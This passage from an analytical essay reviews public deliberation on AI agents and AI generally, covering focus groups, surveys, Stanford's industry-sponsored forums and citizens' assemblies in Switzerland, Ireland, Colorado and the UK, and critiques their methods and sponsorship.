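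In threat-model terms, the parent is the threat to the teenager's privacy. OWASP's security list has no obvious place for harm that a family member causes with an agent that works correctly and has not been hijacked.

Conflicts within the family also led people to ask whom the agent answers to. If one person tells it to keep a secret and another asks what the secret is, it cannot satisfy both. One father doubted that an agent could be accountable to both sides and said he would want it to be accountable to him. Accountability here means loyalty, which is separate from who pays for a mistake.

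Luria and colleagues suggest giving each person a separate agent, perhaps within the same device. This would make it clearer whose interests each agent serves, but the agents would then have to decide what to tell one another. The families discussed a single shared agent, so the study can't show how they would feel about agents that exchange information. Individual settings may not be enough either. In *OurData*, Lee, Ghaiumy Anaraky and colleagues interviewed 10 families about sensors in the home and found that they saw family data as more than a collection of each member's personal data. For instance, a record of when the front door opens is about everyone who lives there.

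The Pittsburgh families strongly disliked the idea of an agent that watches or listens. They were much more relaxed about one that reads emails, texts and search histories, which one parent found "kind of exciting". This is surprising, because ongoing access to someone's messages can reveal at least as much as a microphone. The researchers had asked everyone to set aside concerns about the company behind the agent, and that must explain some of the calm. But the families may also have misunderstood how much such an agent could learn about them. The researchers point to earlier work in which people underestimated how much ordinary-seeming technologies, such as location tracking, can reveal.

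### Who must answer for a machine's work

Dutch focus groups on AI in journalism show how people reason when they have to name someone responsible. For *Public accountability and regulatory expectations for AI in journalism*, Morosoli, Naudts and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people aged 24 to 63 in three focus groups in the summer of 2024. The groups discussed AI-generated news rather than agents, but the problem is similar. A machine produces something, a person or organisation passes it on, and someone else suffers if it is wrong.

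Participants first wrote down their three main concerns about AI-generated content, before others could influence them, and each group then ranked its members' concerns. Next, they looked at AI-generated news items and discussed what they would want to know and what rights they should have.

Their most common answer was that the person who uses the AI is responsible, because that person makes the final decision. One participant imagined a court for computers that could order a system shut down. Another objected that the computer still belongs to someone, and that the owner should answer for it. Others wanted fines for breaking the rules, or a person at the news organisation who checks everything before publication. Several doubted that any of this could work. "Who is going to regulate that?" one asked about a rule requiring watermarks on AI-generated films.

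The principle that the user is responsible works well for a newspaper, because the editor chooses the tool and can check the article, while the readers have no say. In the Lisbon example, the same principle would mean that the traveller pays for the wrong ticket, since the traveller is the one using the AI. The participants might well have rejected that result if asked about it. They seem to have wanted responsibility to fall on whoever could have prevented the mistake. In a newsroom that is usually the user, but with a commercial agent it may be the developer.

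Morosoli and colleagues see a related danger in the demand for human oversight. They mention the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human is blamed for what a machine did despite having little control over it. A journalist who must approve hundreds of AI-generated items a day is in this position, as is a traveller who taps "approve" on a screen.

The researchers set out to learn whom people would hold accountable, and the discussion of rights led to that question, so participants did not raise it entirely by themselves. None of the concerns the researchers coded is about who answers for a mistake. The closest is a lack of human oversight, and most of the others are about false information and the difficulty of recognising it. People had firm views about accountability once the subject came up, but it may not have been what troubled them when they wrote their lists. Consent did come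 up as a concern. One participant did not want AI to take photographs of their face from social media and use them "without my permission".

### Hidden worries or leading questions

If prompting can bring out a worry, it can also create one. A British study, *Public Anxieties About AI* (2024), raises this problem in an extreme form. It began with five focus groups of ten people each, on AI in general. At first 86% of the participants said they had no significant concerns. After hearing specific examples of AI risks, 88% said that they did. (The article also gives the first figure as 85%, which is impossible with 50 people.)

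An anonymous survey of 867 people then found that 96.3% were highly anxious about the speed of AI development, 91% agreed that AI was a significant threat to jobs in their industry, and 88% were concerned about data privacy. Interviews with 53 respondents who volunteered revealed further worries about inequality and about systems whose inner workings nobody can see.

According to the article, people hide their anxiety in front of others to avoid seeming weak or opposed to progress, but admit it when they are anonymous. This is plausible, especially at work, where an employer may be promoting AI. It could explain why the survey found more concern than the groups did at first. But it does not explain the change within the groups, because participants were no more anonymous after the examples than before.

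The examples may have had this effect by making it acceptable to voice a fear people already had, which would support the article's account. They may instead have reminded people of dangers they knew about but that had not come to mind, as seems to have happened with malicious use in Li and colleagues' survey. Or people may have learned what to worry about from the examples, and it would have been awkward to hear a list of risks and still claim to have no concerns.

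The survey can't separate the effect of anonymity from that of wording, because it changed the wording as well as the setting. The survey statements that the article quotes, such as "AI poses a significant threat to jobs in my industry", all lean towards worry. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and here agreement always counted as anxiety. The interview guide included the request "Can you elaborate on your concerns", which implies that the person has some. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to ask the same neutral question in both settings.

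According to the description of the survey, 1 meant strong disagreement and 6 strong agreement, yet the article treats an average of 1.33 on job loss as a sign of great concern. The description is probably wrong, but if it is correct, respondents were hardly worried about their jobs.

The American survey by Mathur and colleagues allows a rough comparison. Its participants also answered privately, but in their own words, and they could say they had no concerns. 36.5% did, far fewer than the 86% in the British groups but far more than one would expect if nearly everyone were anxious and needed only privacy to admit it. This is weak evidence because the countries and questions differ, but it suggests that both the setting and the wording affect the answers. The wording is probably a large part of the reason the British figures were around 90%.

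A worry can be correct even if someone has it only because a researcher asked, for example, what an agent might do with their email. But the person should then be able to explain how the harm would happen, and they can agree with a survey statement without doing so. Like other surveys with a fixed list, the one in *Public Anxieties About AI* was also unlikely to find a risk that researchers had missed, because many of its themes came from published research on AI.

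## A public forum on AI agents organised with technology companies

In November 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on AI agents with 503 participants from the United States and India. The lab organised the poll, called the Industry-Wide Forum, with six companies that have a commercial interest in agents: Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, the delivery service DoorDash, and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses.

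The forum provides rare evidence of what people think about agents once they know something about them. But the companies wanted answers to questions they already had, which may have limited what participants could tell them.

### How the forum worked

The lab has run more than 150 deliberative polls. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which reuses the results of four of them, describes the format. The organisers write the survey questions as statements called proposals, group them by topic and randomly assign participants to small groups to discuss them.

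The discussions take place by video, and software moderates them. It manages the queue of speakers, prompts quiet people to talk, steps in if someone is rude and moves the group through the agenda. According to Meta, which has used the same platform for its own forums since 2022, each group has eight to ten people. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of earlier polls on the platform, reports that polling firms recruit the participants, who are paid for their time. Once a group has covered its agenda, it drafts and ranks questions for a panel of experts.

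The briefing explains each option and its drawbacks. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists several outsiders who checked the briefing for balance and accuracy, including the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology (an American digital rights non-profit) and academics from two Indian institutions. Some of these reviewers also answered participants' questions as experts.

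Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives the forum's two guiding questions as "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" Judging by the published findings, the proposals covered which tasks people would give an agent, what controls they wanted, whether an agent should disclose that it is an AI, and how it should adapt to a user's culture.

### Medical and financial tasks

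Participants favoured agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were cautious about using them for complex medical and financial ones. They became more open to these uses if the agent had privacy safeguards and user controls, such as requiring the user's approval before completing an action.

Two other findings are about consent. Participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and the hotel clerk who answers its messages would need to know this too. They liked the idea of an agent that adapts to local customs, but wanted it to ask about them instead of guessing from a person's location or language.

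An earlier Meta forum on agents had a similar result. In October 2024, 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa took part. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants viewed agents positively but wanted control, and were less comfortable with an agent completing tasks by itself if they couldn't see what it was doing. Because the two forums agree, the finding is less likely to be specific to one country, but the same lab ran both.

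The 2025 result doesn't necessarily mean that people became more willing to accept AI agents during the discussions. Someone could refuse an agent that buys whatever ticket it likes and accept one that asks first without having changed their mind. Neither Stanford's summary nor Meta's gives percentages from before and after the discussions, so we can't tell from them how much of the openness came from deliberation and how much from the safeguards.

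Approval is also a convenient safeguard for the companies, because it costs them little and lets them blame the traveller for a wrong booking. It is less convenient for users, as the complaints about OpenClaw's requests showed. Refunds would cost the companies money, and neither summary mentions them or who should bear a loss.

### What discussion changed in a poll on AI glasses

Another poll from the same month better shows how deliberation affects opinions like these. Meta and the lab asked 261 people in India about AI glasses, which can record and interpret the wearer's surroundings. Glasses that can start recording without a command from the wearer have a kind of standing access to everything the wearer sees. Meta sells AI glasses, so it had a stake in the answers. The table gives some of the results from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026).

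| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Opposition before | Opposition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses are always processing and decide by themselves when to record | 52.5% | 39.4% | 30.1% | 51.8% |
| The glasses work out what to record, but ask the wearer first | 70.1% | 76.1% | 15.8% | 11.7% |
| The glasses record only when the wearer tells them to | 81.0% | 81.2% | 6.7% | 7.8% |
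| The AI assistant decides how people can use the glasses in public | 62.4% | 50.0% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Governments decide how people can use the glasses in public | 64.9% | 74.1% | 20.2% | 16.4% |
| There are no rules on using the glasses in public | 42.2% | 37.0% | 42.4% | 52.2% |

Discussion turned many people against glasses that start recording on their own. Support for glasses that ask first was already at 70% before the discussion, and the small rise afterwards could easily be due to chance. If the agents forum followed the same pattern, its participants probably arrived willing to accept an agent that asks first, and discussion mainly made them warier of one that doesn't. This is only a guess, because filming strangers and paying for flights raise different worries.

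Discussion also seems to have cleared up some confusion. Glasses can't both decide for themselves when to record and record only on command, but before the discussions 52.5% supported the first proposal and 81.0% the second. These add up to 133.5%, so at least 33.5% of participants must have supported both. Afterwards the minimum was

39.4% + 81.2% − 100% = 20.6%.

A fifth of the participants therefore still agreed with two incompatible statements, perhaps because some people agree with most of what they are asked in surveys. The measured support for any single proposal in a poll like this may be too high, and the change between the two surveys is more informative than either figure alone.

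The growing opposition is also evidence that the worry behind it was not just a misunderstanding, because participants still had their concerns after a briefing and a session with experts. They said that constant recording "disrespect[s] other people that may not want to be captured", and they feared that someone could leak or misuse the footage. They made exceptions, for example for emergencies and for people with disabilities who use the glasses to interpret their surroundings.

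The 261 people did not closely match India's population, although the lab describes them as representative. Only 17.6% lived in rural areas, where most Indians live, about 45% had a degree, and 2.3% were 65 or older. More than a third used AI tools for one to three hours a day for work or school. The poll is therefore best read as the considered opinion of fairly young, urban and educated Indians, many of whom already used AI a lot.

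### Refunds and accountability in the Global Dialogues

In the sixth round of the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, a survey series on public attitudes to AI, large majorities wanted automatic refunds and agents that ask before acting. Most respondents also held the builders of AI primarily accountable, rather than users or regulators. Among people who used AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it made an error.

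Together, these responses come closest to a public answer to the traveller's question. Many people apparently think the company behind the agent should pay for the wrong ticket without arguing. The Dutch focus groups leaned towards blaming the user, but they were thinking of a newsroom as the user.

The word "builders" is still ambiguous. One company may have trained the language model and another may have turned it into a travel agent, and it is unclear from the survey's summary which of them people had in mind. Accountability could also mean explaining or fixing the mistake instead of paying for it.

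The finding about approval is stronger than the one about refunds because the people who preferred an agent that asks first did so even if it made the agent slower. The Collective Intelligence Project mentions no such drawback for refunds, and most people would like their money back if it's free. Support might fall if refunds meant a higher subscription price, or an agent that refused to book anything nonrefundable. A deliberative poll would be a good way to find out, because its briefing can explain these drawbacks and participants can discuss whether refunds are worth them.

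The survey also found little trust in the institutions that might enforce a right to a refund. Family doctors were the most trusted, followed by AI chatbots, while elected representatives, civil servants and social media platforms ranked near the bottom. People in Asia tended to trust AI companies more than government, and in Europe it was the other way round. So people who agree that builders are accountable may disagree about who should enforce that accountability.

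People in both the survey and the forum wanted agents to ask permission, but the two results are not independent evidence. According to Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the organisation developed the survey round in close partnership with the forum, and the results then informed the forum's work. The summary of the survey presents early findings and does not give the wording of the questions or explain how the organisation chose its sample. A reader asked for both in a comment under the post.

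### Could participants raise another harm, or reject agents?

Both of the forum's guiding questions assume that people will use agents. Participants can answer by proposing limits and safeguards, but someone who thinks agents should not handle other people's medical records at all has to object to the question before answering it.

The way Meta chooses forum topics makes some harms less likely to come up. Meta looks for subjects that are significant, broad and difficult, meaning that they involve dilemmas or tough trade-offs. For agents, the Collective Intelligence Project gives the examples of convenience, privacy, speed, efficacy and oversight, which a user can weigh against each other in private. But the user and the company have conflicting interests over who pays when an agent buys the wrong ticket, so the company has less reason to put that question to a vote.

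Participants can still raise harms that no proposal mentions, and in the glasses poll they did. The proposals about recording concerned how much control the wearer should have, but participants also brought up bystanders who hadn't consented to being recorded. When they discussed a future in which many people wear the glasses, some worried about cumulative harms, such as losing their critical thinking and autonomy. Others said that people who misuse the glasses should be held accountable. The briefing's lists of pros and cons may have suggested some of these concerns.

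The lab's report gives exact percentages for every proposal, but it describes these other worries, which came up in discussion, with phrases like "many participants". Readers can't tell whether the fear of losing critical thinking was common, or whether it grew during the event.

Unusual worries are also less likely to get from the small groups to the experts. With eight to ten people in each group, the agents forum would have had between 50 and 63 groups. Suppose one person in every group worried about being left with a nonrefundable ticket. If each group sent on only its most popular questions, every group might leave this one out, even though at least 50 people shared the worry. In the glasses poll, 85% of participants prepared with an optional chatbot that the lab had loaded with the briefing materials. It would not answer questions that were irrelevant to those materials. This restriction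 keeps a chatbot from making things up, but it doesn't help someone whose worry the briefing left out.

Rejection is also hard to express in the ratings. Participants can oppose any proposal, and about half opposed glasses that record by themselves. But the five proposals about using the glasses in public covered only who should decide (individuals, companies, governments or the AI assistant) or whether to have rules at all. None would have banned the glasses from public places. A person who wanted a ban would probably have supported government control, as would people who wanted only light regulation, so the 74.1% who supported it could include both. Similarly, a participant in the agents forum who wanted no agents in medicine would appear in the summaries only as "cautious".

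Outright opposition to AI isn't a fringe view in the United States, one of the forum's two countries. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards are in place. The poll was about AI as a whole, and many of the same people might be happy to let an agent book a restaurant. But a forum that asks only how to use agents can't find out how many people would rather not have them.

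### The dispute over company sponsorship

Critics of the forum draw much of their material from its launch statement, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. The statement says the event would "improve product market fit", build trust and legitimacy with users, and help the industry develop common standards. It acknowledges that agents carry significant risks but does not list finding unknown ones among the event's aims.

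People objected to this kind of consultation long before AI agents existed. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, ranked forms of public involvement by how much power they give people. She classed consultation as a form of tokenism, because those in charge can listen and then do as they please. Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and colleagues applied a similar criticism to AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), warning of "participation-washing". A company could, for instance, cite its consultation to make its product look legitimate.

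Company-sponsored deliberation has since become common enough for political scientists to study it. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines the purpose, design and outcomes of projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had commissioned. Some members of the public are suspicious of such projects. When the Collective Intelligence Project announced that it was joining the forum, one reader replied that users "already don't trust the institutions & organizations you've partnered with".

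The organisers reply that companies are making these decisions anyway, and make better ones if they hear from people who have thought about the subject. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents* argues that deliberation makes people weigh the complexities of an issue, so companies learn more than "top-of-mind reactions". Tech Policy Press published a similar case for bringing the public into AI governance, citing the forum and Meta's earlier ones as examples. A company is also well placed to act on what it hears. Meta says its forum on virtual reality played a direct role in its decision to add a tool that detects speech in public virtual worlds.

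Outside vetting is the organisers' main protection against bias. Reviewers should catch false or one-sided statements in the briefing, but they are less likely to catch a missing subject unless they can add to the agenda. One reviewer, the Collective Intelligence Project, also advised the forum and described itself as joining the companies in convening it, so it was partly reviewing its own work. The organisers' account gives no such role to the Center for Democracy and Technology or the Indian academics.

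Taking part in these events may make people more favourable to AI. In all ten national samples from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose, by between 1 point (South Africa, 2024) and 12 points (Turkey, 2024). This could be seen as company-funded persuasion or as learning. But the glasses poll ended with majority opposition to a feature that Meta might well have liked to sell, and Meta's partners at Stanford published the result, which suggests that a sponsor doesn't simply get the answers it wants. The sponsor's influence on which questions people answer is a more serious problem, and vetting the briefing does little to solve it.

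The companies are also not obliged to act on the answers. Austin argues that the governance of AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. The forum's organisers made a serious attempt to make it representative and promised to publish their findings, but participants cannot hold the companies to them. Meta's page on the agents forum, updated in March 2026, lists what people said but names no product that changed as a result.

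Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, announced a second Industry-Wide Forum for later in 2026, with more companies and a broader scope. Its results do not seem to have appeared by early December. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* describes an invitation-only symposium planned for July 2026, with topics including "perceived risks and concerns in AI adoption" and ways to overcome obstacles to it. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026), which describes a collaboration with the lab on forums about agents, expresses the hope that they will help society move towards working with AI "rather than resistance or fear". That goal calls for caution when looking for neglected risks, because a fear that is an obstacle to adoption can also be correct, and a project that measures its success by adoption has little reason to check.

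In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a citizens' assembly that is independent of both AI companies and national governments. They note that safety evaluators can't reassure a rival company or government if AI companies engage them and set the thresholds they judge by. A public forum may have much the same problem if its sponsors help set the questions. Most assemblies on AI so far have depended on public bodies or universities.

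## Citizens' assemblies and juries on AI

In November 2025, a Swiss university held a citizens' assembly on AI for the French-speaking part of the country. Forty residents heard evidence over four days and agreed on a list of proposals, none of which mentions AI agents. The assembly still helps in finding neglected risks because it shows what happens to people's worries when they have to turn them into recommendations that others will accept.

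### How the Swiss assembly worked

The AI centre of EPFL, a federal technology university in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, an association that specialises in assemblies chosen by lot, designed and ran the process. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers invited people at 7,000 addresses, which the Federal Statistical Office had picked at random, to fill in a questionnaire. Of the 734 who did, 177 were willing to attend all four days, and 40 of them were selected by weighted draw.

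The weighting adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection so that the assembly would resemble the region in age, sex, education and political views. Graduates, for example, made up 44.0% of those who answered the questionnaire, 49.2% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the assembly. The draw could not correct for interest in AI. Only about one person in ten had answered the letter, and people who felt they knew too little about AI had probably dropped out before the draw.

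On the first weekend, participants heard an introduction to AI, talked with two members of parliament and questioned experts. They then listed issues in small groups and voted on them, which left eight clusters. On the third day they cut these to five by merging some and setting one aside as a separate theme. Each issue went to one of five working groups, so about eight people wrote the first draft of each proposal. On the last day, the whole assembly discussed the drafts, settled disputes by vote and watched the organisers edit the final wording on a large screen. The final report does not give vote counts or name the issue participants set aside.

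### The proposals and the harms behind them

EPFL counts 20 proposals, but its list contains 19, because the fifth issue has three proposals and the others have four. The French version that participants approved, EPFL AI Center's *Rapport Assemblee Citoyenne IA 2025*, also lists 19. Participants seldom wrote down which harm a proposal was meant to prevent, so the harms in the table are inferred from each proposal's issue and objective.

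| Harm to prevent | Proposals | Examples | Relevance to agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs and income | 4 | A tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses; retraining | Applies if agents replace workers |
| Dependence on AI and loss of human contact | 4 | Help for people dependent on AI; more money for sports clubs and theatre | Could apply, but written about AI in general |
| Scams, cybercrime and misuse of data | 2 | Courses on avoiding scams; a federal task force | Applies if criminals use agents or trick them |
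| Confusion between human and AI work | 2 | A label that certifies human creation | Slight, since the label covers works and not messages |
| Use of authors' work without permission | 2 | A right to refuse | Slight |
| None stated | 5 | A federal AI office; research funding; an independent audit body | Depends on what the new bodies choose to cover |

The number of proposals is a poor guide to how much each harm worried people. In the survey, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% said the same about job losses. Yet four proposals addressed jobs and none addressed loss of control. When respondents chose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, 40% picked preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, while only about 17% picked preventing unemployment and supporting workers. Half were very concerned about biased or unfair decisions, which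 also received no proposal of their own. The 40 participants may have had different priorities from the other respondents, but the format also evened out the numbers by giving each of the five chosen issues the same number of places.

Participants came closest to discussing agents in the preamble, which draws on their closing remarks. They "do not support AI making decisions in their place", and they wanted limits on how much AI systems can decide autonomously. They also wanted everyone to be free to choose whether to use AI. Neither demand became a proposal, so no one is assigned to carry them out. It is also unclear what the demands would mean in practice. For example, a traveller who asks an agent for "a week in May" has let it decide which week, and the hotel clerk who answers the agent's messages has not chosen to deal with AI.

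The label for human creations seems surprising, given that 90% of survey respondents thought AI systems should always tell people when they are dealing with a machine. Such a label would help a novelist whose books compete with generated ones, but not the clerk, who couldn't tell whether an unlabelled message came from an agent or from a guest who never applied for a label.

### An Irish jury, a Colorado law and a panel at a summit

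Three other groups worked under different rules.

| Process | Members | Subject | How they reached a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | 40 | AI in general | Discussion, with votes to settle disputes |
| Irish citizens' jury, September to December 2024 | 24 | AI in health care | At least 80% had to accept each recommendation |
| Colorado AI Act deliberation, October 2025 | 202 across the US and 52 from Colorado | Automated decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and health care | Individual survey answers |
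| People's Panel on AI, November 2023 | 12 planned | The UK's AI Safety Summit and the events around it | A joint list of seven recommendations |

IPPOSI, a body that brings together Irish patient groups, scientists and industry, organised the jury. Saintraint (2025) reports in *IPPOSI Citizens’ Jury on AI in Healthcare* that an independent process selected the 24 jurors from 371 applicants, using census data to balance the group. After six online sessions with experts, the jurors met for a weekend to draft recommendations. They rated each one on a five-level scale from "Love it" to "Loathe it". A recommendation passed if at least 80% chose the middle level, "Live with it", or better, so five opponents could block it if all 24 jurors voted.

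The jury passed 25 recommendations. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* reports that they included a regulator with the power to impose penalties and a separate commissioner to handle complaints from the public. According to Silicon Republic's *Citizens’ jury wants an AI healthcare regulator in Ireland* (2025), jurors supported using patients' data to train AI by default, provided that patients were clearly informed and could opt out. They also wanted patients to be able to get a diagnosis or treatment without AI "where feasible". That condition could matter a great deal, because a hospital that has rebuilt a department around AI may soon be unable to offer care without it.

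The Colorado deliberation was a deliberative poll, so participants did not have to agree on anything. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that the poll concerned a state law on predictive systems, such as software that scores job applicants, and not generative AI. The law is therefore relevant to agents only when they help make that kind of decision. The law was more specific about remedies than most assemblies are. The Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, notes that people turned down by such a system could get a statement of reasons, correct wrong data and, where feasible, appeal to a human. They could not sue under the law because only the state's attorney general could enforce it.

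The lab compared the participants with control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. This is an advantage over the Swiss design, because a control group helps separate the effect of the discussion from that of news stories published during the deliberation. But the Colorado groups are small. If the lab compared only the final answers of the 52 participants and the 67 controls, a difference of up to about 18 percentage points could be due to chance. For the national groups, the figure is about 9 points.

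In 2026, Colorado replaced the law that participants had been judging, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains. A 2026 bill in the Colorado General Assembly provides for correcting data and asking for human review, so legislators were still considering at least some of the remedies that people discussed.

### What the People's Panel thought of the experts' agenda

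The People's Panel on AI is the most direct case of members of the public judging what experts chose to discuss. In November 2023 the UK government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park for governments, companies and researchers. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the discussions, including one on how people might misuse the most advanced AI to threaten global safety. HVM, the firm that facilitated the panel, describes in *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023) the plan to choose 12 people by lot to attend the AI Fringe, a series of public events held alongside the Summit. The panel also watched recordings of the Summit's closing session, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023).

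At the end of the week, members said they welcomed the attention to jobs, education, elections and regulation, and the comparisons with safety in aviation and nuclear power (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). They had wanted to hear more about the climate, the power of technologists, the harm AI already does through social media, and how citizens could take part in decisions.

The panel also wanted to hear more about "practical safety systems" to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. This complicates the common idea that experts worry about catastrophe while the public worries about everyday life. The experts had the danger on their agenda, but the panel complained that it had heard too little about what anyone would do about it. Of the three forms of neglect, this is closest to an unmeasured risk.

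The panel's verdict is a limited measure of what the Summit left out. Its members could not attend the roundtables, where experts may have discussed some of the subjects the panel found missing. A dozen people can't represent a country. The lists don't mention agents, but few people had used one in 2023, so we can't infer anything about today's worries from that omission.

### Why recommendations lose the route to harm

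All three groups that had to agree on recommendations asked for new institutions. The Swiss participants wanted a federal office, an audit body and a task force on cybercrime. The Irish jurors wanted a regulator and a commissioner, and the People's Panel wanted a global governing body.

One reason is that people agree more easily on an institution than on a danger. Suppose one juror fears that a hospital will leak her records and another fears that its software will miss his tumour. They might disagree about which is more likely, but both can vote for a regulator. An 80% threshold strengthens this effect because each added detail gives someone a reason to object, so the recommendation that passes mentions neither fear.

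Unlike a complaint on Reddit, recommendations often specify who should act and sometimes who should pay. The Swiss participants wanted to tax AI providers that cause lasting job losses, while the People's Panel suggested that employers pay into a retraining fund. Both ideas would shift part of the loss from workers to companies.

They were less clear about compensation for individual mistakes. Penalties usually go to the state, and a patient can win a complaint without receiving any money. A regulator's investigation might satisfy the traveller whose ticket was for the wrong week, but it would not refund the fare.

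Rejected recommendations can also contain worries, though they are hard to interpret. The Irish jury did not pass one that called for an assessment of AI in mental health treatment. Some jurors may have thought the assessment unnecessary, and others may have wanted no AI in mental health care at all. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents considered more than 50 recommendations on how local government should use AI and approved 35, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. The 15 or more that failed would be worth checking for neglected risks, because an unfamiliar danger is less likely to win broad agreement. The Irish process included a minority report, according to iheed's *Shaping the Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025).

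### From a recommendation back to a threat model

An analyst can try to infer the danger behind a recommendation. The Irish jury's call for contingency plans is a good example to use because the jury named both a cause and something to protect. The table shows two ways to fill in the four fields of a threat model.

| Field | In the recommendation | If the system stops working | If the system makes unnoticed errors |
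|---|---|---|---|
| What is at risk | Patient care and safety | Prompt treatment | A correct diagnosis |
| From whom or what | "Potential failures in AI systems" | A technical fault or a cyberattack | A software update that makes the system miss some tumours |
| By which steps | Not stated | The hospital no longer has enough staff to read scans; scans pile up; a patient's cancer spreads | Doctors trust the result and send the patient home; nobody notices for months |
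| Who bears the loss | Patients, by implication | Patients waiting for results | Patients wrongly told they are healthy |

Everything in the last two columns is guesswork. The guess about a system that stops working has some support. In May 2021 a ransomware attack forced Ireland's health service to shut down its computer systems nationwide, and jurors may well have remembered it. A contingency plan also suits a breakdown better than an unnoticed error, but this infers the fear from the remedy, and people often suggest a familiar remedy without having one particular danger in mind.

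A hospital could prepare for a breakdown by keeping enough radiologists on call, but to catch hidden errors it would have to keep comparing the software's results with those of radiologists, even when everything seemed to be working.

If the analyst takes the recommendation to be about hidden errors and then finds that expert lists neglect them, the discovery is the analyst's, because nothing in the recommendation shows that the jurors had thought of those errors. The text alone supports only the conclusion that the jurors feared AI failures in hospitals and wanted someone to plan for them, and specialists already list that danger.

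Organisers could avoid much of this guesswork by publishing the reasons for each recommendation. In 2023, 30 Australians served on a jury about using AI to detect and diagnose disease. The University of Wollongong's *National Australian Citizens’ Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare* includes a programme with time for both reasons and disagreements. Even one sentence of explanation would often be enough to choose between two threat models. Where no reasons were recorded, a researcher can still ask the jurors.

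### How much the chosen experts matter

Participants in an assembly learn much of what they know about the subject from people the organisers invite. In the Swiss case, the main speaker was Marcel Salathé, who gave the introduction on the first day and spoke again on the second. EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* mentions that he also co-directs the centre that organised the assembly. The centre and a foundation funded it.

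Salathé's introduction covered open AI models and Swiss initiatives. The participants later proposed lasting public funding for AI research, citing as examples EPFL itself, other Swiss universities and Apertus, a language model EPFL helped develop. In the exit survey, they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. On average, they also reported a more favourable view of AI than before.

None of this shows that Salathé was biased. Before the assembly, 57% of survey respondents already had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies, so participants might have favoured public research regardless of who spoke. The high neutrality score is only modest reassurance, though, because participants can't easily tell which arguments the speakers left out. A better test would give two similar assemblies different speakers and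 compare their proposals. With a control group like Colorado's, researchers can measure the effect of the whole event but not of any one speaker.

The proposals themselves are a rougher clue to what participants cared about. Participants probably would not have named Apertus without hearing about it from an expert. But they also urged people to keep human friends and wanted more money for scouts and sports clubs. An introduction to AI is unlikely to have suggested these ideas, so they are better evidence of participants' own concerns.

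Experts and organisers had interests in other processes too. Richard Greene, the Irish health service's chief clinical information officer, sat on the panel that oversaw the jury. RTÉ's *Public asked for their views on AI in healthcare*, a report on the search for jurors, already mentioned accountability, so jurors' interest in it may not have been spontaneous. The jurors could at least cross-examine the witnesses. In Australia, the programme allotted an opening statement to the professional body for radiologists. Radiologists know better than most people what software can miss in a scan, but it may also replace their work.

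Organisers who favour more public involvement can also influence an assembly. Connected by Data, which organised the People's Panel, campaigns for communities to have more say over data and AI. The panel recommended putting citizens "at the heart of decision making" and keeping the panel going. Its members may have reached this view through their experience of the week, but they had already been told in the invitation that their verdict mattered.

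### Assemblies on agents

No citizens' assembly devoted to AI agents seems to have met or been announced by early December 2026. The Industry-Wide Forum was about agents, but as a deliberative poll it did not ask participants to write joint recommendations.

The nearest alternative to an assembly on agents is a series of three workshops in 2025, where members of the public and people from various sectors imagined future agents by telling stories and building rough prototypes. Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues (2026) report in *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* that experts and laypeople struggled to find a shared language. An assembly on agents would face the same problem from the start, since many participants would not know how an agent differs from a chatbot.

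Broader assemblies are under way or proposed. In Brussels, organisers planned for about 65 residents to meet in autumn 2026 to discuss responsible digital technology. Hannaert (2026) explains in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* that staff from FARI, a non-profit AI institute, would advise them and help analyse their proposals. Salathé hopes to extend the Swiss assembly to the whole country. In Scotland, a report called for a citizens' assembly after a one-day event with 99 participants, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance.

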